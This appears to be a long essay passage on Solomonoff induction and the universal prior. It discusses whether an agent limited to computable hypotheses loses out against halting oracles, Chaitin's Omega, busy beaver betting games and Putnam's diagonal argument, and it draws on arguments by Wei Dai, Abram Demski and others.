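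The universal predictor can do this because it has something like a halting oracle built in. Anyone who could calculate the universal prior exactly could also solve the halting problem. Suppose we want to know whether a program halts, and we write a second program that prints a particular string if the first one halts. We can run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that have printed the string, and this total rises towards the string's exact prior. Once the gap is smaller than the weight of the second program, that program has either already printed the string or never will.

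The AI in Dai's story would therefore need a device like the one it declares impossible. If it is an ordinary computer running an approximation, it has no such device, so the bound of 2 log N does not apply to it. It might forecast the box's answers badly but could still learn to trust them, which is a separate and much easier task.

### Chaitin's Omega

The halting sequence is predictable because its information is spread so thinly. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number that packs the same information as tightly as possible. Take a universal machine for which no valid program is the beginning of another, and let coin tosses supply the program one bit at a time. The probability that the machine halts is Chaitin's Omega:

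Ω = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that halt

Its value depends on the choice of machine but always lies between 0 and 1.

The lecture notes show how the first n binary digits of Omega solve the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. The method runs all programs side by side and, each time one halts, adds 2^(−length) to a running total. Once the total passes the number given by the first n digits, less than 2⁻ⁿ remains to be added. Any program of n bits or fewer would add at least 2⁻ⁿ if it halted, so any that is still running will run forever. Twenty digits of Omega are therefore enough to determine which of about a million programs halt, while the halting sequence would use a million digits to record the same answers.

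Omega has so little repetition that it is incompressible. Any program that prints its first n digits must itself be about n bits long. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) points out that Omega seems fairly accessible, since a program can produce an endless series of fractions that rise towards it, yet its digits count as random under the most standard definition. According to *Representations of Omega in Number Theory*, a program that tries to predict infinitely many of the digits does no better than guessing, even if it knows all the earlier ones.

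The universal predictor can't do better either. It loses about one bit per digit on Omega, as it would on coin tosses. No binary sequence can make it do much worse, because one of its hypotheses is the fair-coin measure, which loses exactly one bit per digit on any such sequence.

Here the restriction to computable worlds makes the agent's predictions much worse. An agent that gave a prior of one in a million to the hypothesis "these are the digits of Omega" would lose at most 20 bits in total. After a million digits, the universal predictor would be about a million bits behind. However, that agent would need to work out what its hypothesis predicts, which no program can do. No computable forecaster could match it, so no program could have avoided the universal predictor's loss.

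Dai asked what would happen if a human used uncomputable physics to think uncomputable thoughts. Someone with a working halting oracle at home could calculate each digit of Omega before it appears and predict it perfectly, while the universal predictor, which receives only the digits, would keep losing one bit on each. The regret bound does not apply here because the person and the oracle together are not a computable forecaster. But if the universal predictor also receives the oracle's answers, the person loses this advantage. A program can calculate Omega from those answers, so the predictor will fall behind by at most a fixed number of bits. The observations the agent receives therefore matter much more than whether it had the right hypothesis beforehand.

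### Digits on a sheet of paper

A variation on Dai's story seems to bring back the original problem. The aliens supply a sheet of paper that they say lists the first thousand digits of Omega. Over several generations, mathematicians check some of the digits and find each one correct. Humans would grow more confident in the rest of the sheet. One might expect the universal predictor to treat each success as luck and keep giving the next digit a probability of one half, since it cannot distinguish Omega's digits from random ones.

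That expectation is wrong, because the sheet is part of what the agent has observed, and "the next digit that the mathematicians confirm will match the one on the sheet" is a computable rule that requires only copying. Suppose the copying rule takes 30 bits more to describe than the rule that the checked digits are coin tosses, and ignore all other hypotheses. Each successful check doubles the odds in favour of copying. The odds are about a thousand to one against copying after 20 checks, equal after 30, and about a thousand to one in favour after 40. At that point, the agent gives the next digit on the sheet a probability of 99.95%.

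The regret bound confirms this for the full universal prior. Consider the hypothesis that the n digits on the sheet are coin tosses and that the checks will repeat them. It loses n bits on the sheet and nothing on the checks, so the universal predictor loses at most n bits plus a constant on the two together. Because Omega is random, the predictor must already have lost nearly n bits on reading the sheet. That leaves only a constant for all of the checks, however long the sheet is. (An agent that is physically part of the world it predicts may have trouble learning even to copy.)

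The same reasoning applies to the black box. An agent can try to predict what the box will answer, or whether later events will confirm the answer. On some sequences, no computable agent can predict the answers well. But a customer mainly wants to know whether to rely on them, and "if the box outputs 'never halts' for a program, nobody will ever see that program halt" is another simple computable rule. Every time scientists run a program and find that the box was right, this rule gains weight over the alternatives. Even an ordinary computer could learn it. An AI that reasoned well with computable hypotheses should therefore tell people to expect the box to keep passing their tests, and would have no reason to call its record so far pure chance.

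### Forecasting without believing

The agent still cannot learn that the box is always right. Under the universal prior, the probability that the box is right about all of the first N programs is two to the power of minus the total loss, which tends to zero because the loss grows without limit. After a great many correct answers, the agent is usually almost certain that the next one will be correct. But it gives an arbitrarily small probability to a long enough run of future answers all being correct, and zero probability to the box being right forever. The agent that expected the next ten ravens to be black, while being certain that exceptions existed, was in the same position.

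Someone who believed in the oracle would disagree with the universal predictor about that infinite future, but this would hardly affect the score. The bound on the universal predictor's loss rises by only about 20 bits between the first million answers and the first billion, spread over 999 million forecasts.

One can argue that it is a mistake to ask what the restricted agent loses, because the universal predictor has no beliefs about the world. It assigns probabilities only to strings of observations. In support of this, Sterkenburg describes a theorem showing that the coin-flip definition, which does not mention possible worlds, gives the same family of priors as averaging over a list of hypotheses. If the hypotheses are only a convenient way of writing down a forecasting rule, it makes little sense to complain that one of them is missing.

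The opposing view is that the predictor's programs can themselves have beliefs about uncomputable things. A program can contain the axioms of set theory, use them to define a halting oracle, and make forecasts on the assumption that the box is one. Finite machines already reason about infinite objects. In December 2026, a Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem by constructing an operator on an infinite-dimensional space, and *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the proof passed three independent proof checkers. If programs that assume an oracle exists are reasonably short and forecast well, the universal predictor will give them a lot of weight.

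It is less clear that the agent as a whole then believes the box is an oracle. A program gains weight because its forecasts succeed, so evidence can't distinguish two programs that make the same forecasts for different reasons. Suppose one program models the box as an oracle and another models it as a fast computer that will fail only on questions nobody will ever ask. If their forecasts are identical, the ratio of their weights depends only on the programs' lengths and never changes. The first program's weight is therefore not the agent's probability that the box is an oracle. In the same mailing-list discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski accepted that a computer could only approximate a richer prior, and so could not strictly beat Solomonoff's. He still hoped to find a prior that would let an agent explicitly recognise a halting oracle when the evidence was good enough.

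I think the first view is right about the universal predictor as Solomonoff defined it, but if so, the predictor is a poor model of a scientist. A physicist who found that the fine-structure constant encodes which machines halt would want to know why, and might look for the same pattern in other constants. The universal predictor could forecast their digits well once they began to arrive, but it has no statement of the pattern to reason from.

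A person who could inspect the agent's programs might recognise in them the theory that the digits record the halting problem, even though no single program in the class applies it correctly to the whole sequence. The programs that do best on the halting sequence all use the same instructions, which are to run every program and see which ones halt, and differ only in a stored number. As the record grows, each number eventually fails and a longer one replaces it, but the instructions stay the same.

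The missing belief matters more for facts that nobody will observe. Any one consistent set of axioms can settle only finitely many digits of Omega, so some digits on the aliens' sheet may be impossible for anyone to check, even though each is either right or wrong. Someone who trusts the aliens can believe that the unchecked digits are right, while a predictor of observations has no forecast to make about them. Lacking this belief does no harm to an agent that wants only to predict what it will see, but it could matter to an agent whose goals concern the world itself.

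## Does the restricted agent choose worse?

The regret bound keeps the universal predictor's log loss close to that of any computable forecaster. But most decisions have consequences that log loss does not measure, such as money won or lost. In the 2009 mailing-list discussion, Dai looked for games in which an ordinary person would beat a universal agent, which gets its probabilities from the universal predictor and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

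### A sequence that always proves the agent wrong

In one of Dai's games, players guess the next digit of a sequence and score a point for each correct guess. An opponent with an extremely powerful oracle computes the universal predictor's forecast before each digit, then shows the digit the predictor considers less likely.

The universal agent never scores. A player who always says 0 scores whenever the agent says 1, which must happen infinitely often. If the agent said only 0 from some point on, every later digit would be 1, and the predictor would learn to expect 1s. *Does Solomonoff always win?*, a 2011 LessWrong post, adds that either "always say 0" or "always say 1" must be right at least half the time.

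The agent's log loss is still good. It loses at least one bit on every digit, because it never gives the digit that appears a probability above one half. But its mixture includes the fair-coin measure, which loses exactly one bit per digit, so the agent's total loss exceeds one bit per digit by at most a fixed amount. If the fair coin has a weight of 1/1024, that amount is 10 bits. Each time the agent is at least 60% confident in the wrong digit, it loses at least 0.32 bits more than the fair coin does, so this can happen at most 31 times. A similar limit applies to any confidence level above 50%, so the agent's forecasts approach 50–50. The guessing game penalises a wrong guess equally whether the agent was 50.0001% or 99% confident, and the agent makes infinitely many wrong guesses with confidence close to 50%.

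Yudkowsky replied that this game needs an adversary strictly more intelligent than the agent. He expected good forecasts to lead to good decisions in environments that are not "devilish". This seems reasonable for most of nature. The weather, for example, does not depend on anyone's forecast. *Does Solomonoff always win?* objects that calling hostile environments rare requires a prior over all possible worlds, including uncomputable ones, and nobody has one.

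A real agent could also meet a hostile environment even if physics is computable. The talk *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes the contest between predictors and evaders as an arms race in computing resources, in which a side that can simulate every possible opponent always wins. An ordinary program on a faster computer can therefore defeat a computable predictor, just as Dai's opponent defeats the universal one.

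However, the game gives no reason to add uncomputable hypotheses. Ebtekar (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, asked whether the universal agent could do about as well as every computable rival on every sequence. Tor Lattimore replied that no agent without a source of randomness can do this. Whatever its prior, on some sequence it guesses wrong every time, while one of the two players that always make the same guess is right at least half the time.

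### Other ways to keep score

The agent would do better if it could choose its guesses at random and the opponent could not see the result in advance. In the discussion of *Does Solomonoff always win?*, Paul Christiano suggested a method called multiplicative weights. The agent gives each computable strategy a weight, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its guess. It then reduces the weight of every strategy that guessed wrong, for example by 1%. With that reduction, if a strategy starts with a weight of 1/1024, the agent will on average make at most 1% more mistakes than that strategy, plus about 693 further mistakes.

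For log loss, the universal predictor keeps the gap below a fixed number. *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now* asks whether a better method could do the same in a game where each correct guess earns a dollar, and a reply suggests that random walks rule it out. Suppose a wrong guess also costs a dollar and the digits are fair coin tosses. Every method breaks even on average, but after a million tosses the better of "always say 0" and "always say 1" is ahead by about $800 on average. This lead grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so no method can stay within a fixed amount of the better of the two on every sequence.

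In another game, players start with some money and can bet any part of it at even odds. Suppose the agent puts a share p of its money on 1 and the rest on 0, where p is its probability for 1. Its money is then multiplied by twice the probability it gave to the digit that appears. After n digits, its starting money has grown by a factor of

2ⁿ × ξ(x)

where ξ(x) is the probability that the mixture gave to the whole string. A rival who bets in the same way on the forecasts of predictor i has a factor of 2ⁿ × μᵢ(x). Since ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x), the agent always has at least w(i) times as much money as the rival. If w(i) is 1/1024, it can never fall more than 1,024 times behind.

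Even Dai's opponent could not ruin an agent that bet this way. The agent would lose a little each round, but its net stakes would shrink as its forecasts approached 50–50, and it would always keep at least 1/1024 of its money. An agent that maximised its expected amount of money would bet everything on the more likely digit, and the opponent would bankrupt it as soon as its forecast was not exactly even. The two agents can have the same hypotheses and forecasts and differ only in what they maximise.

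There are also games in which no method can match every computable rival. *Does Solomonoff always win?* gives an example in which the agent chooses +1 or −1, and then the world chooses +1 or −1. In every later round, the agent receives the product of the two numbers. Whatever probabilities the agent uses to choose, the world can pick a number that keeps the agent's expected payoff at zero or less in every later round. A rival who happened to choose the same number as the world would earn one unit per round. The rival would have had no better reason for that choice than the agent had for its own, so the agent's loss does not reveal a fault in its reasoning.

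### Betting on the busy beaver

Dai wanted an example in which the person wins for a good reason and nobody is working against the agent, so he used the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n internal states and two symbols takes before halting when started on a blank tape, excluding machines that never halt. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The numbers eventually grow faster than any function a program can calculate. If a program could calculate a number at least as large as BB(n) for every n, it could solve the halting problem by running each machine for that many steps.

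Suppose someone believes that the next digit will be 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). Nobody can calculate the expected payoff, BB(101)/BB(100), but it is easy to prove that it is more than one, so the person knows that the bet is better than a sure payment of one unit. Dai concluded that a computable reasoner can use an uncomputable probability distribution, because choosing between two options requires knowing only which has the higher expected payoff, and a proof can sometimes establish this without calculating either value.

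Demski described such beliefs as incompletely specified probabilities, since a person can prove only some facts about them from their axioms. Some theories of reasoning represent incomplete beliefs with sets of probabilities. Dai acknowledged that for many pairs of choices, nobody could prove either one better. A person would then need a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which Dai did not have.

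That bet involves an absurdly large payoff, as does the well-known problem of Pascal's mugging. At Yudkowsky's request for a more natural case, Dai designed a game in which no single payoff exceeds one unit. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, BB(2) ones and a zero, BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on, with the number of states doubling each time. In every round, the player chooses between two options:

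- a sure payment of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is about 10⁻³⁰
- a bet that pays 1 if the next digit is 0 and nothing otherwise.

A person who knows how the sequence works can see that betting on 0 every time is a bad policy. It earns one unit per run of ones, while the sure payments over a run of BB(2ⁿ) ones add up to BB(2ⁿ)/2¹⁰⁰. With eight states, that total is already far more than one unit. The person cannot calculate it but can prove that it is larger.

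A player might do better still by betting only in well-chosen rounds. For example, there are fewer than 10²⁵ machines with eight states, so a player could simulate them all during the game and bet on 0 only when the run's length matched the number of steps that one of them took to halt. This would certainly win one unit, at a cost of less than 0.00001 in sure payments. But the number of possible lengths soon becomes too large for this to be profitable. Dai argued that after the first few runs, no computable strategy does better than always taking the sure payment.

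The universal agent bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Dai argued that it would repeatedly do this at the wrong times. After seeing a run of BB(2ⁿ) ones, the agent can describe twice that number, or three times its square, in far fewer than 100 extra bits. Dai inferred that it would give each of these lengths a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and bet on 0 when the next run reached that length. The actual run would be much longer, so the agent would lose a sure payment with each bet. Over infinitely many runs, it would fall behind the person without limit.

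One objection is that these mistakes become so rare that they hardly matter. Dai answered with a sequence whose runs grow much more slowly. Each run's length is the smallest number above the previous run's length that takes more than 100 bits to describe, given all the runs so far. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or fewer, so each run is at most 2¹⁰¹ digits longer than the one before.

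### Does the agent keep losing?

Dai's argument has a gap, because an outcome with a short description need not keep a fixed probability. Suppose an agent sees only ones. "The next digit is 0" always has a short description, but the universal predictor's probability for 0 tends to zero. A program that prints ones and then a single 0 must specify the position of the 0, and all but finitely many positions take more than 100 bits to specify.

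The same applies to a program that reproduces the busy beaver runs so far and then makes the next run twice as long as the last. It must specify the run at which the doubling starts, so programs that start doubling later tend to have less weight. As simple guesses keep failing, the agent may eventually give all of them probabilities below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and stop betting on 0. Dai did not rule this out, so his claim of an unlimited loss remains unproved.

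Another problem with the slower game is that a player can take the sure payment until a run is as long as the previous one, then bet on 0 until it appears. This strategy gives up at most 2¹⁰¹ payments of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ each, worth two units, and always wins one unit. It beats always taking the sure payment if the runs grow by less than 2¹⁰⁰ digits at a time. Requiring a much longer description, perhaps 1,000 bits, would make the player give up too much for this strategy to work. But a sequence whose runs end only at lengths that are hard to describe is also quite close to one designed to surprise the universal agent.

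Even if someone repaired the argument, the result would depend on how the agent values payoffs over time. Each mistake loses the agent only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ units, so the total loss becomes large only if the game continues almost indefinitely and later payoffs count as much as earlier ones. At a billion rounds per second, a run of 2¹⁰⁰ digits would take about 40 trillion years. An agent that discounted future payoffs enough to make their total finite could lose only a finite amount.

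The person's method of choosing is sound, but a very short program could also follow the policy "always take the sure payment." The universal agent does not learn from how well this policy has paid, because it uses programs only to forecast the digits and then calculates expected payoffs from those forecasts. An agent that used Christiano's method would give weight to the policy directly, and in the long run would earn almost as much as the person without adding any uncomputable worlds to its hypotheses.

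### What a halting oracle would be worth

An agent might lose much more if it refused to buy, build or rely on a halting oracle. Many mathematical questions are about whether a particular program halts. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A program can check the even numbers in order and halt if it finds an exception, so the conjecture is true if and only if the program never halts. Another program could search for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, no one can prove their consistency from the axioms alone, but an oracle could confirm it with a single answer about whether the program halts.

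An oracle would also be useful to engineers. They could write a program that runs a control system on every possible series of inputs and halts if the system ever enters a dangerous state. If the oracle's output is that the program never halts, no series of inputs can put the system in a dangerous state.

The oracle still could not answer some questions. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, is true if and only if a search for another pair always succeeds, wherever it starts. One answer about halting does not obviously settle this, because it is a claim about infinitely many searches. The oracle could determine whether the conjecture has a proof in a given set of axioms, since a program can search through all proofs.

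*Polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* describes a sheet of paper with a thousand digits of Omega on it. Someone could use the sheet to answer any of these questions that can be written as a program of at most 1,000 bits. In practice the sheet would be almost useless, because the time needed to extract the answers grows about as fast as the busy beaver numbers.

The black box in Dai's story takes an hour to answer whether a program halts, however long the program would run. It could also produce the sheet. It can answer whether Omega is greater than one half, because a program can add up the weights and halt if the total passes one half. Each further question of this kind gives another digit, so the first thousand digits would take about six weeks.

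An agent that already has a working box can learn from its record to rely on it, but an agent without one may never build it. Suppose a physical theory implies that a halting oracle is possible, but building one would take 20 years and a great deal of money. A physicist who believes the theory may think this worthwhile. The universal agent has no hypothesis under which the device answers every question correctly forever, though it does have hypotheses under which nobody ever catches the device in a mistake. If those hypotheses have too little weight, the agent will not build the device and will never see the answers that could change its mind. The regret bound does not rule this out, because it compares forecasters who see the same observations, and the physicist who builds the device will see different ones.

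This is probably the most serious way the restriction could lead to worse decisions. But an agent with uncomputable hypotheses could make the same mistake if it gave them too little weight, and a universal agent that had read the physicist's arguments might find a computable reason to expect the device to work.

### Changing the prior

Dai wondered what would happen if an agent built an oracle and began to use it in its reasoning. The agent and the oracle together might behave like a larger agent with an uncomputable prior. But a Bayesian agent is not supposed to change its prior, and it would see no reason to, because its forecasts have the best expected log loss by its own probabilities.

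Conditioning on the oracle's answers would help the agent somewhat. But its computable hypotheses can use only the answers it has received so far, whereas an agent with an uncomputable prior could take account of all the answers at once.

Dai compared his position with Schmidhuber's proposal for a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such a machine can choose a better strategy without calculating its exact expected payoff, much as the person does in the busy beaver game. Dai thought it should also look for changes that are likely, but not proved, to be improvements. He also objected that the machine starts with fixed axioms about its environment. These play the same role as a prior, and someone would still have to decide what they allow.

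### Uncomputable models in everyday reasoning

Demski made a more ordinary case for uncomputable models in *The Importance of Uncomputable Models* (2009). He observed that many familiar objects are stable patterns. A soap bubble returns to a sphere after a slight disturbance, and a grasshopper's metabolism keeps its body within the limits it needs to survive. When people think of something as an object, they usually assume it will keep returning to roughly the same state.

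Demski compared this with a computer that runs for ever and may keep revising its answer. Its output is the answer it settles on, if there is one. No program can always tell whether such a computation will settle, even with a halting oracle. He argued that people who treat objects as stable are therefore using an uncomputable model of the world. They rarely try to prove that an object is stable, but assume it is and learn from experience when they are wrong.

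Demski thought his argument was probably weakest on the question of time. People usually care whether something settles quickly, and a program can check whether a computation settles within a stated number of steps. He replied that this check can take more work than reasoning about stability in the abstract. He also noted that his imaginary computer, unlike a bubble, has no outside disturbances to recover from.

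Demski's earlier essay, *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* (2007), argues that an AI needs models that are definable but not computable, because physicists and mathematicians use them all the time. Both essays make a good case for letting an agent reason with uncomputable concepts. It is less clear that the agent also needs uncomputable worlds in its prior. Demski assumes that human reasoning is computable, and if it is, the universal predictor already includes the forecasts of programs that reason about bubbles and grasshoppers as people do.

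## Can the class be widened until it leaves nothing out?

Adding uncomputable worlds to the class still leaves some worlds out, because anyone who can define the enlarged class precisely can use the definition to construct a world outside it. The construction is easiest to follow for predictors that someone could build.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In the 1950s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to develop a formal logic of inductive reasoning. Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He objected that no method can do both.

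Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, a program can calculate the predictor's forecast before each digit and then write down a digit to which the forecast gives a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half, however many digits it has already received.

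A toy predictor only counts digits. If k of the first n digits were ones, it gives the next digit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. When that probability is exactly 1/2, we set the next digit to 0.

| Digits so far | Probability of 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The digits alternate for ever. A child would notice, but the counting predictor's forecasts just settle towards one half.

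We can improve the predictor by giving half its weight to the rule "0 and 1 alternate, starting with 0". It now learns the alternating sequence quickly, but it fails on a different one. Its first forecast gives 0 a probability of 3/4, so the new sequence starts with 1. That refutes the added rule and leaves only the counting, so the full sequence is 1001010101 and so on. We could add a rule for this sequence too, but the same procedure would produce another sequence on which the predictor fails.

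A program can only approximate some forecasts, so it may be unable to tell whether a forecast is exactly even. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, shows that this doesn't matter. If the program calculates each forecast to within 0.01 and picks the digit with the lower estimated probability, the predictor gives that digit a probability of at most 0.51. The predictor therefore loses at least 0.97 bits on every digit, while one that has the program built in loses nothing.

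### Levin's way round the argument

The mixture of all computable measures meets Putnam's first condition but not his second. Solomonoff's other proposal was to weaken the second condition in the hope of meeting both, and Leonid Levin made this proposal mathematically rigorous.

The idea comes from the theory of computable functions. Suppose a program could list every function that takes a whole number and always returns a whole number after a finite calculation. Then we could define a new function that, given n, runs the nth function on n and adds one. It would be computable but could not be on the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list is complete. The contradiction disappears if we also allow programs that sometimes run forever, because the nth program may never finish on input n, leaving no result to add one to. A program can list all programs of this more general type.

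Lower semicomputable semimeasures make the same allowance for probabilities. A program can list them all, and their sum, with suitable weights, is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure. This sum dominates each of the others, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it, and the regret bound relies on this inequality.

But a forecast is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), which can rise or fall as the running totals for x1 and x increase. Suppose that after an hour of calculation the totals are 0.02 for x1 and 0.03 for x, which makes the forecast 67%. A day later they might be 0.02 and 0.06, giving 33%, and a week later 0.05 and 0.06, giving 83%. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no other method of calculation avoids this problem, because the universal predictor is not lower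 semicomputable, even though the universal prior is.

Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof that no program can approach the predictor's forecasts from below. If one could, it could be used to build a sequence as follows. The program checks the forecasts after 1, 11, 111 and so on until it finds one that gives another 1 a probability above one half. It must find one, because an endless run of ones is computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence. The program then writes a 0, starts another run of ones, and repeats the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor infinitely often favours a 1 when the next symbol is 0, so it has not learned the sequence, which is a contradiction.

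The forecasts are only limit-computable: a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close any guess is. Leike and Hutter consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal, since an ordinary machine can't approximate anything beyond it. Even some modest changes to the universal prior fail this requirement. For some universal machines, a variant that ignores programs that print a few digits and then stop printing is not limit-computable, because it depends on which programs will keep printing forever.

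We could start again with the class of all limit-computable predictors. But a machine with a halting oracle can compute anything limit-computable, so Putnam's original argument applies to such machines as it did to ordinary ones. We could then allow semimeasures that a machine with a halting oracle can approximate from below. That class has a universal member, but its forecasts again fall outside the class. Sterkenburg notes that these two proofs alternate at every higher level.

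He concludes that there is no universal prediction method. This is right for methods that someone could use. A person has to stop calculating and announce a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. The universal predictor can still serve as a benchmark, because the regret bound holds whether or not anyone can run it.

### Approximations that never agree

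Solomonoff described his theory as a "gold standard" for real systems to approximate, for instance by limiting how long each program may run. But two approximations can disagree forever about the same data.

Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the universal predictor for some choice of universal machine and limits. Both toy predictors therefore qualify. After the sequence 0101010101, the improved predictor gives a probability of more than 99.9% that the next symbol is 0, while the counting predictor gives one half, and more data will not make their predictions converge.

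In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth turned this into a dilemma, which Sterkenburg summarises. Critics of Solomonoff's theory object that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary and that none of the resulting predictors is computable. Defenders can answer that in any computable world, predictors built on different machines almost surely agree in the end, and that we can approximate these predictors. But the approximations need not agree in the end, so defenders can't rely on both answers at once.

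A defender could accept only approximations that rule out the same worlds. That would restore agreement, but it requires assuming in advance that certain computable worlds are impossible, and the theory was meant to avoid such assumptions. A defender could instead say that the agent really has the universal prior and uses the approximation only to estimate its own beliefs. It is hard to see what would make this true of a physical machine whose every forecast comes from the approximation.

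### Are neural networks approximations?

Some researchers have used Solomonoff's theory to help explain why neural networks work so well. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote that the theory had "arguably solved the century-old induction problem", and another group described transformers, the networks behind modern language models, as approximations of the theory.

The experiment Sterkenburg discusses in most detail is a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues of networks that learn Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one bit. They set a network's parameters at random many times and recorded which function it computed. Functions with short descriptions under a standard compression method came up far more often, and the probability roughly halved with each extra bit of description. Mingard and colleagues saw a qualitative similarity between this distribution and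 the universal prior.

Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that Solomonoff's theory explains it. Every predictor favours sequences that are short in some code, so a preference for simplicity doesn't distinguish neural networks from other predictors. The universal predictor is special because it learns every computable pattern, which no actual network can do.

This argument seems right about universality, but it is less decisive against the more specific claim that a network's forecasts are close to those of a time-limited predictor built on a particular universal machine. Researchers can test that claim if they fix the machine in advance. We would learn something about the network from a close match, but much of the explanation would depend on the choice of machine, and researchers would still have to say why that machine suits the data that networks are given in practice.

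### Priors built on stronger machines

If an ordinary universal prior gives halting oracles zero probability, we might build a prior from machines that have a halting oracle. An agent with this prior could come to believe in the aliens' black box. However, these machines have their own halting problem, and none of them can solve it, for the same reason that no ordinary program can solve the ordinary halting problem. Dai objected in 2005 that the new agent would give zero probability to a box that solved this harder problem. A prior based on any type of computer has the same fault, because it gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for that type.

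Mathematicians call this series of levels the arithmetical hierarchy. A claim at the first level is that some number has a property that a program can check, such as being a step at which a certain program halts. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". The twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two, belongs to the second level. An oracle one level above the halting oracle would settle it.

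Schmidhuber enlarged the class in smaller steps by changing what a machine may do with its output. An ordinary machine in this theory can't alter a digit after printing it. He considered machines that may revise earlier digits as long as the output never moves backwards in alphabetical order. Such a machine can write out Chaitin's Omega, because the running total of the weights of halting programs only rises. A prior based on these machines gives Omega a positive probability, so an agent using it would avoid the universal predictor's endless losses on Omega's digits.

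He also proved that this prior dominates every member of its own class of semimeasures. A semimeasure belongs to the class if, for any string x, a program can approach from below the total probability of all strings at or after x in alphabetical order. The probability of x is the difference between two such totals, so it is limit-computable.

Hutter worked out which of the standard classes have a universal member:

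| Class | Has a member that dominates the whole class? |
|---|---|
| Computable measures | No |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes |
| Schmidhuber's alphabetical class | Yes |
| Limit-computable measures | No |

Schmidhuber's class shows that Solomonoff's is not the largest class a limit-computable prior can dominate, and there is no largest one. For any limit-computable prior, there is a limit-computable measure that it does not dominate. The average of the two is still limit-computable, and it dominates both that measure and every measure the original prior dominated.

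One could go further and let machines revise their output freely. Some programs would then never settle on an answer, and Schmidhuber showed that no program can identify all of these, even if it can change its verdict on each one finitely many times. Demski noted in the discussion with Dai that the resulting prior is not even limit-computable. He suggested approximating part of it by using a theorem prover to find descriptions that provably settle. An agent could do this today, but it would give no weight to descriptions that settle but can't be proved to.

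Dai had hoped to skip the whole hierarchy with his prior over descriptions in set theory. Set theory can define a halting oracle, an oracle for machines that have one, and so on through every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so this prior gives all of them some probability. But he soon found that the prior has gaps too.

### The smallest improbable number

In 2009, Dai argued against every candidate for a universal prior, whatever type of machine or language it uses. He based his argument on Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twenty words". That phrase seems to define the number in eleven words.

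Let P be any probability distribution over the whole numbers, and let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 2^(−1,000,000). (Dai used a far smaller threshold.) Such a number exists because at most 2^1,000,000 numbers can reach the threshold. We have described x in one short sentence, so a distribution that favours things with short descriptions should give x much more probability than P does. P is therefore not universal.

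Dai's phrase, unlike Berry's, does not lead to a contradiction, because x is a definite number once P is fixed. The argument shows only that P assigns x a low probability even though x has a short description.

This example is less damaging to the universal prior than it looks. If a program of a million bits or fewer printed x, that program alone would raise x's probability to at least the threshold. So no such program exists, and x's low probability is correct by the universal prior's own standard. The short sentence identifies x without giving a way to calculate it. Someone who thinks such sentences should count will want a richer prior, but a similar sentence about that prior would raise the same problem.

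Demski first replied that probability need not depend only on description length. He asked whether the argument would survive if we required only that a universal prior dominate other priors. Dai answered with a version of the argument that does. Given a prior P, we can define a rival that assigns a probability of 1/3 to the first number that is extremely improbable under P, 1/9 to the first that is vastly more improbable still, and so on, and that otherwise follows a scaled-down copy of P. The rival's probabilities for these numbers exceed P's by factors that grow without limit, so P doesn't dominate it.

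Hutter's proof about computable distributions uses almost the same construction and is easier to check. It divides the whole numbers into blocks of size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The twentieth block has 524,288 members, so P must give the least likely of them a probability of at most 1/524,288. The rival distribution Q gives the member of block n that is least likely under P a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)), and gives every other member zero. These probabilities sum to one. In the twentieth block, Q gives that member 1/420, which is at least 1,200 times as much as P does, and this minimum ratio keeps growing in later blocks. If a program can calculate P exactly, a program can calculate Q too.

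This answers Demski's first reply. He also suggested that "the smallest number that P considers improbable" might not be well defined, because he thought the phrase referred to every level of Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages at once. In that hierarchy, each language can express truth only for the languages below it. Dai replied that for any particular P, the phrase needs at most one level above P. Demski agreed that a problem would arise only if we tried to talk about all well-defined priors together. Dai needs to refute only one proposal at a time, so this concession is enough.

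Demski's last suggestion was that a prior might still be acceptable even if the argument applies to it, if there were a good explanation of why this does no harm. Yudkowsky's reply, that Solomonoff's prior only has to compete with computable forecasters, is such an explanation, and it works for log loss. The rival that this prior fails to match is not computable, so nobody could use it to make better forecasts.

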